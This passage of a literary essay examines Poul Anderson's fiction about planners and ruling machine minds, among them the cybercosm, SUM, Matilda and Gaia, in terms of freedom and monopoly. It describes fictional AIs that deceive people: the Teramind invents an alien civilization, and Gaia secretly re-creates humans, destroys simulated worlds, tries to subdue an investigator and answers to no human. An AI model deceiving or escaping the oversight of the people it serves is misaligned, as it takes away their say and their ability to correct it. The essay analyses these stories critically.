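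Anderson thought the civilizing process had conditioned everyone's wants, so he couldn't rule out these cases by insisting that people's wants be entirely their own. He needed some way to tell upbringing from manipulation, and he didn't offer one in 1973. One possible test is whether a person would keep the want after learning where it came from. A man can learn that he got his distaste for theft from his parents and go on feeling it, but someone who has spent thirty years studying an alien civilization will probably stop when he learns that the Teramind made it up.

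With that amendment, the people whom the Teramind deceives no longer count as free, at least to the extent that the deception has shaped what they want. The rest of the majority still do, because they know about the citizen's credit and the long peace and like both. On Anderson's own definition, then, the cybercosm mainly wrongs the few who want to go, which counts against reading the novels as showing that it oppresses everybody. It could have righted much of that wrong by selling Lirion his antimatter.

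### Whether the conflict is contrived

Shackley suspects that Anderson created an artificial conflict for the sake of the story. In his view, a government that wanted the best for everyone would find out what the malcontents wanted to do and help them do it. He imagines another future history in which people and AI cooperate on a cosmic scale.

In an earlier post, Shackley contrasted the cybercosm with the Machines in Isaac Asimov's *I, Robot*, which run the world economy for humanity's good. In a later story, the Machines have phased themselves out because they came to regard self-determination as the greatest human good. The sophotects, he notes, instead set their own goals and see a free humanity as a threat. He expects that real minds of this kind would go their own way and let humanity do the same.

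Sean Brooks, a regular commenter on the blog, had found the conflict convincing when he read the book. He replied in 2018 that he was less sure than some people that all conflicts can be resolved, with or without force. The novels give him some support, since the sophotects plan to outlive the present universe, and in that time even a tiny colony could grow into a serious rival. Anderson leaves readers to infer this. Lirion tells Venator that the cybercosm's ends are "not remotely human", and Venator silently agrees, but neither explains what those ends are.

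Shackley is right that the cybercosm could have tried cooperation and that Anderson doesn't explain very well why it didn't. But the case against its rule holds even if conflict between people and machines isn't inevitable, because a single ruler can decide against cooperation and nobody can overrule it.

### A hero who is a machine

Anderson can hardly have objected to machine minds as such, because Guthrie is one for most of the series and Venator is one by the third novel. Chuan, who tells the Teramind's lie, is human. None of the heroes tries to revive the Lyudovites' lost cause.

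Varga's 1994 review describes Kenmuir's choice as one between human freedom and "soulless, machine perfection", which makes the machines sound like the problem. The American Spectator's *Harvesting Assumptions and Stars* makes nearly the opposite criticism, faulting *Harvest of Stars* for Anderson's materialism and his apparent assumption that artificial intelligence must eventually supplant human intelligence.

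The free colonies have superhuman minds too. According to Kirkus Reviews, the settlers on Amaterasu have developed a planetary consciousness, or Life Mother. Shackley writes that Life Mothers guide the ecologies of whole planets and grow new bodies for downloaded people. Anderson had allowed government a role in ecology in 1973, and here he gives that role to a superhuman mind without making it a tyrant. However, the colonists have several star systems to live in, and no Life Mother is trying to keep humanity within its reach.

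All this suggests that Anderson objected to a monopoly of rule, whether people or machines held it. He still preferred flesh, and at the end of *The Fleet of Stars*, Guthrie and Fenn wake on Amaterasu in newly grown organic bodies.

### Fireball's power

If Anderson's objection is to monopoly, Fireball ought to worry him too. Publishers Weekly describes space in the first novel as "ruled by the vast Fireball corporation". Fireball had done more than anyone to lower the cost of launching people off the Earth, so in a sense it had made leaving possible. But a company that dominates space also has much control over who leaves, rather like a government with the only large stock of antimatter. Its founder is a download, so he need never retire or die.

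Fireball's prosperity also left most people behind. In *The Stars Are Also Fire*, Guthrie visits Edmond Beynac and his wife Dagny on the Moon, and they discuss the "Low World", the vast majority who can find no real place in the high-technology universe. Beynac calls Guthrie one of the enlightened super-rich. Shackley asks what is so enlightened about a technology that enriches its owners and leaves no place for everyone else. The question is fair, since people were already losing their purpose under human owners well before the cybercosm took over.

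In Fireball's defence, its staff could resign, and most didn't want to. It offered them exciting work, high pay and a sense of belonging that few people on Earth had. It also didn't claim to govern everybody, though it backed the committee that divided the Moon among Lunarian lords, and it later fought the World Federation.

Fireball never goes as far as the merchants of the Polesotechnic League did. Guthrie leaves for Alpha Centauri, and the company he leaves behind dwindles. The novels never show what the company would have done with another century of dominance, and Anderson's account of the League gives little reason to expect Fireball would have behaved well.

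## Planners and ruling computers in Anderson's other fiction

Anderson wrote about planners for half a century, and at the start he was on their side.

### The Psychotechnic Institute

Anderson published most of the Psychotechnic League stories between 1949 and 1957. They begin after a nuclear war in 1958, when scientists develop psychodynamics, a science for predicting and steering how societies behave. David Afsharirad, in his *Preface* to the collected stories, describes a Psychotechnic Institute that works in secret to make people more rational, unite them under one government and get them into space. Green Man Review's *Poul Anderson's The Complete Psychotechnic League, Volume 1* adds that a secret organisation within the United Nations manipulates people and events, occasionally by assassination, and that Anderson meant its members to be the good guys. They want prosperity, individual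 freedom and a world in which another war is impossible.

The Institute's opponents are worse than the Institute. In "The Sensitive Man" (1954), a politician with ties to an authoritarian movement kidnaps one of its members. Later in the series, automation throws masses of people out of work. An anti-technology movement takes over the Earth around 2170 and abolishes the Institute. A rebellion soon overthrows the new regime, but nobody revives the Institute, and by the twenty-fourth century a dark age has begun. A reader could easily conclude that humanity had needed its secret managers.

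According to Afsharirad, Anderson had mostly abandoned the series by the late 1950s, partly because he had become uncomfortable with it, especially the United Nations' role in it. When Anderson discussed what is evidently the same series with Poole and Scott, he gave only one reason, that World War III "did not come off on schedule". Both explanations may be true.

The series fits his account that he began as a standard twentieth-century liberal. But even then he distrusted some governments that wanted to manage people. In 1953 the magazine *Astounding* ran both "Un-Man", in which the United Nations is turning into a world government, and "Sam Hall", which is about a police state and its computer.

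### "Sam Hall"

In "Sam Hall" the United States rules the world and watches everyone. Its central computer, Matilda, records every transaction and long journey. It keeps the information on punched cards and has no intelligence of its own, as William H. Stoddard points out in *Rising up against universal surveillance and the imperial state*. He describes a vicious circle in which the empire causes unrest, the unrest makes the government paranoid, and its surveillance causes more unrest. William Howell (1996), in *Short story reviews*, traces the idea to a bicycle trip through Europe, where petty regulations had annoyed Anderson.

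Thornberg, the secret police official in charge of Matilda, turns against the government after it arrests a relative of his. He alters the records to hide the connection, then feels guilty about disowning him. In his anger he invents a criminal called Sam Hall, after the murderer in an old English song, and adds him to the files. The police waste manpower hunting Sam Hall, and the rebels use his name as a rallying cry. The trick presumably works so well because the police rely on Matilda for nearly everything and have little to check its records against.

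The rebels, whom Anderson calls Libertarians, win. Howell says that Matilda is destroyed, but Stoddard, who describes the closing conversation, says that the new government intends to shut Matilda down but wants to keep using it while putting things in order. Stoddard's account is more specific, and it makes the ending much less cheerful, since governments often keep temporary powers. Anderson commented that if people who love freedom ward off tyrants in time, revolution may "never be necessary".

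### "No Truce with Kings"

Ten years later Anderson made something like the Psychotechnic Institute the antagonist of "No Truce with Kings" (1963), which is set in California centuries after civilisation has collapsed. Local lords are fighting a central government that wants to build a large, strong state. The government has the help of the Espers, a quasi-monastic order whose members claim psychic powers that turn out to be alien technology. The aliens have been using the order to steer humanity towards peace, because their science predicts that people will otherwise destroy themselves. When the lords' men capture San Francisco and find them, the aliens have to explain why their plan for peace has caused a war, and they plead that their science is not exact.

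In *Inspiration for Poul Anderson's "No Truce with Kings"* (2010), Anderson's widow, Karen Anderson, calls this a reversal of the Seldon Plan, the scheme in Isaac Asimov's Foundation stories by which a mathematician's forecasts guide the galaxy through a dark age. Colonel Mackenzie tells the aliens, "You knew what was right for us," and complains that human beings had no say. He would presumably have objected even if the plan had worked. Karen Anderson writes that an adult is entitled to make his own mistakes. That principle is good for most of life but less convincing for wars, which kill many people who had no part in the mistake.

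The anarchist economist David Friedman wrote of the story that "The bad guys are good guys too. But wrong." Stoddard quotes him and agrees in *War, centralization, good intentions gone wrong*. Stoddard calls the story a tragedy because its winners may come to regret their victory, and he doesn't consider their feudal society an ideal. Anderson didn't quite consider it one either. When Poole and Scott assumed he did not believe in feudalism, he answered, "Well, I don't know." Later in the interview he said an aristocracy might work reasonably well for a few generations, but he would not recommend one, because "where it will end is all too obvious".

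He had also written the story to order. The magazine's editor had sent him a grey picture of an archer aiming at something like a rocket, and he needed a plot to fit it. However, nothing in the picture required him to put social workers in the rocket.

### "Goat Song"

In "Goat Song" (1972), a computer called SUM governs the living and stores the personalities of the dead, whom it promises to resurrect one day. From the Heart of Europe's *Goat Song, by Poul Anderson* gives the fullest account of the plot. The unnamed narrator, who sings old songs, has lost the woman he loves. He seduces SUM's human spokeswoman, the Dark Queen, gets into the castle that houses SUM and asks for his lover back. SUM agrees, provided that he does not look back on his way out, but he looks back and loses her. He returns to the world, preaches revolution against the machines and finally gives himself up to the women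 of a primitivist cult, one of whom kills him.

This is the Greek myth of Orpheus, and the title translates the Greek word from which we get "tragedy". Anderson took the backward glance and the killing from the myth, and the Dark Queen from Jean Cocteau's film *Orpheus*, so they are poor evidence of his views on government. But he added the revolt himself. In the best-known versions, Orpheus mourns after he loses Eurydice and doesn't try to overthrow Hades. Anderson also made his underworld something that human beings had built and then handed themselves over to. From the Heart of Europe reasonably calls the result a "libertarian parable".

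SUM rules largely through people's hope that it will give back their dead. Someone who earns his own living can do without a government's money, but only SUM can offer resurrection. People can apparently go and live in the wilderness, but they have to leave everyone they have lost in SUM's keeping, so it hardly needs guards to stop them. Anderson's right to leave does not help much against a ruler with a monopoly on something people can't bear to give up.

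SUM also doesn't have to prove it can keep its promise as long as the resurrection stays in the future. The living have to trust SUM, much as the singer has to walk out of the castle trusting that his lover is behind him. He loses her because he wants to see for himself. His doubt is understandable, and a government that punishes people for checking its claims deserves some suspicion.

If SUM can keep its promise, though, it offers more than any government ever has, and the singer's revolution is alarming. Smashing SUM would presumably also destroy the stored dead, including the woman he went to fetch, and nobody can ask them what they think. He is also compromised as a rebel, because he accepted SUM's terms and turned against it only after he lost by them. Like Thornberg, he starts from a private grief rather than a theory of rights.

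Anderson didn't make life outside SUM's control look safe either. From the Heart of Europe compares the story with Arthur C. Clarke's novel *The City and the Stars* (1956), in which a young man from an unchanging, mechanised city also finds new meaning in the country. Clarke's country people live in a civilised town, and his hero lets the city adjust to what he has discovered. In Anderson's wilderness, ordinary laws do not hold, and the singer dies there. Anderson seems to sympathise with the revolt, but he had read enough about Iceland not to expect people without rulers to be gentle.

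Anderson noticed that the story resembled one by Harlan Ellison that he had read at a writers' conference in 1966, and he wrote to Ellison about it a month or so later, so he wrote the story only about three years after "No Truce with Kings" appeared. It was published later because the first magazine to buy it folded.

### *Genesis*

In *Genesis* (2000), according to Poul Anderson Appreciation (2017), human beings can't cross the distances between the stars and die out on Earth, whereas in the Harvest of Stars novels they survive by leaving. The conscious machines in *Genesis* spread through the galaxy, but one of them, Gaia, stays to look after the Earth.

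Gaia and her predecessors do the job well for a very long time, protecting the planet from asteroids, comets and the radiation from exploding stars, among other dangers (Poul Anderson Appreciation, 2016). In an early episode, Laurinda Ashcroft plans the first of these rescues. Publishers Weekly's *Genesis* (2000) describes her as a "human interface" to the supercomputer that later becomes part of Gaia. Nothing suggests that Anderson disapproved of the rescues, since defence and ecology were the two jobs he had been willing to leave to government in 1973. But Damien Broderick's review of the novel (2000) also mentions an episode in which the emerging Gaia holds rival clans in check until they are paralysed.

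Much later, the swelling Sun is going to destroy the Earth, and Gaia wants to let it. Other minds in the galaxy find this perverse and send one of their number, Wayfarer, to investigate. Christian Brannock, an engineer who uploaded his mind when he was about to die, comes with him. Brannock discovers that Gaia has secretly re-created human beings and let them loose on the Earth. She speaks to them in the forms of gods, as Poul Anderson Appreciation (2024) explains. She also runs "emulations", simulated histories full of people. Kirkus Reviews says that the emulations cause untold numbers of these people great suffering, and that Gaia tries to subdue Brannock when he learns about the humans on Earth. She destroys an emulation when it is not going to turn out as she wants, according to Cthulhu Writes' *Book Review* (2015).

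This is horrifying because the people are conscious, although Cthulhu Writes could not see why it should horrify anybody if they are only virtual. Each is a part of Gaia but experiences a whole human life as an individual. They can't work out that their world is artificial, or that Gaia may switch it off at any moment.

Many of Gaia's people are free by Anderson's old definition, in which freedom is a cage that reaches further than one wants to fly. But that definition leaves out that somebody else owns the cage. The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that the slave of a kind master is unfree even if the master never interferes, because the master could interfere at any time. This describes Gaia's people much better, since they make their own daily choices but she decides whether their world continues.

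Gaia has no right to kill the people she made just because they would never have lived without her, any more than parents have a right to kill their children. In 1973 Anderson dismissed "I didn't ask to be born" as a typical adolescent complaint, but it is much more reasonable from someone whom Gaia made for an experiment and who cannot leave it.

Brannock and an uploaded copy of Laurinda oppose Gaia, and one of the new humans sets out on a quest to help one machine against the other. Anderson leaves the result open. In the last line "she", presumably Gaia, is "waiting for the judgment from the stars". So Gaia has to answer only to other machines, and the people she made have no say in the judgment.

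### Automation in the Polesotechnic League

The computers of the Polesotechnic League govern nobody. Anderson credited them with reinforcing individualism, because a few people could use them to replace a bureaucracy. This would hold even if they were as intelligent as SUM, because they have many owners with different purposes. A customer or an employee who dislikes one owner can try another, which nobody under SUM can do. Matilda is no more intelligent than a filing cabinet, but it is dangerous because a single government controls it.

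Anderson told Poole and Scott that industrialism "provides for more individual diversity than any other system". He also described his novel *The Byworlder*, in which a managerial state nominally runs everything but makes no great demands on people, so most of them go their own way.

But Anderson had shown automation ruining people's livelihoods in the Psychotechnic stories. The League's merchants have a frontier, and Anderson said that free enterprise must have elbow room to survive. A labour-saving machine makes a man more independent if he can buy one and set up for himself somewhere, but otherwise he may just lose his job. Even in Anderson's example, only the few people overseeing the machines gain independence.

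The merchants also manage other people's societies when it suits them. In *The Man Who Counts* (1958), the merchant Nicholas van Rijn is marooned on a planet whose winged inhabitants are at war, and he manipulates them and their societies to keep himself and his companions alive. Anderson thought it was probably his most explicitly pro-capitalist novel. Van Rijn manipulates the natives much as the aliens manipulate humans in "No Truce with Kings", but he is the hero. Unlike the aliens, he has no theory about what the natives should become, and he goes home afterwards.

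The League as a whole does not leave. Costello's 1972 essay in Reason quotes an early story that calls it a "super-government", which grew while the official governments stayed divided. Anderson told Poole and Scott that a merchant's power, unlike a government's, doesn't stop at the edge of a territory. He saw obvious analogies with multinational corporations and nineteenth-century American railways. Automation doesn't stop the companies from becoming a cartel, and it may even help, since a cartel is easier to hold together when only a few people have to agree.
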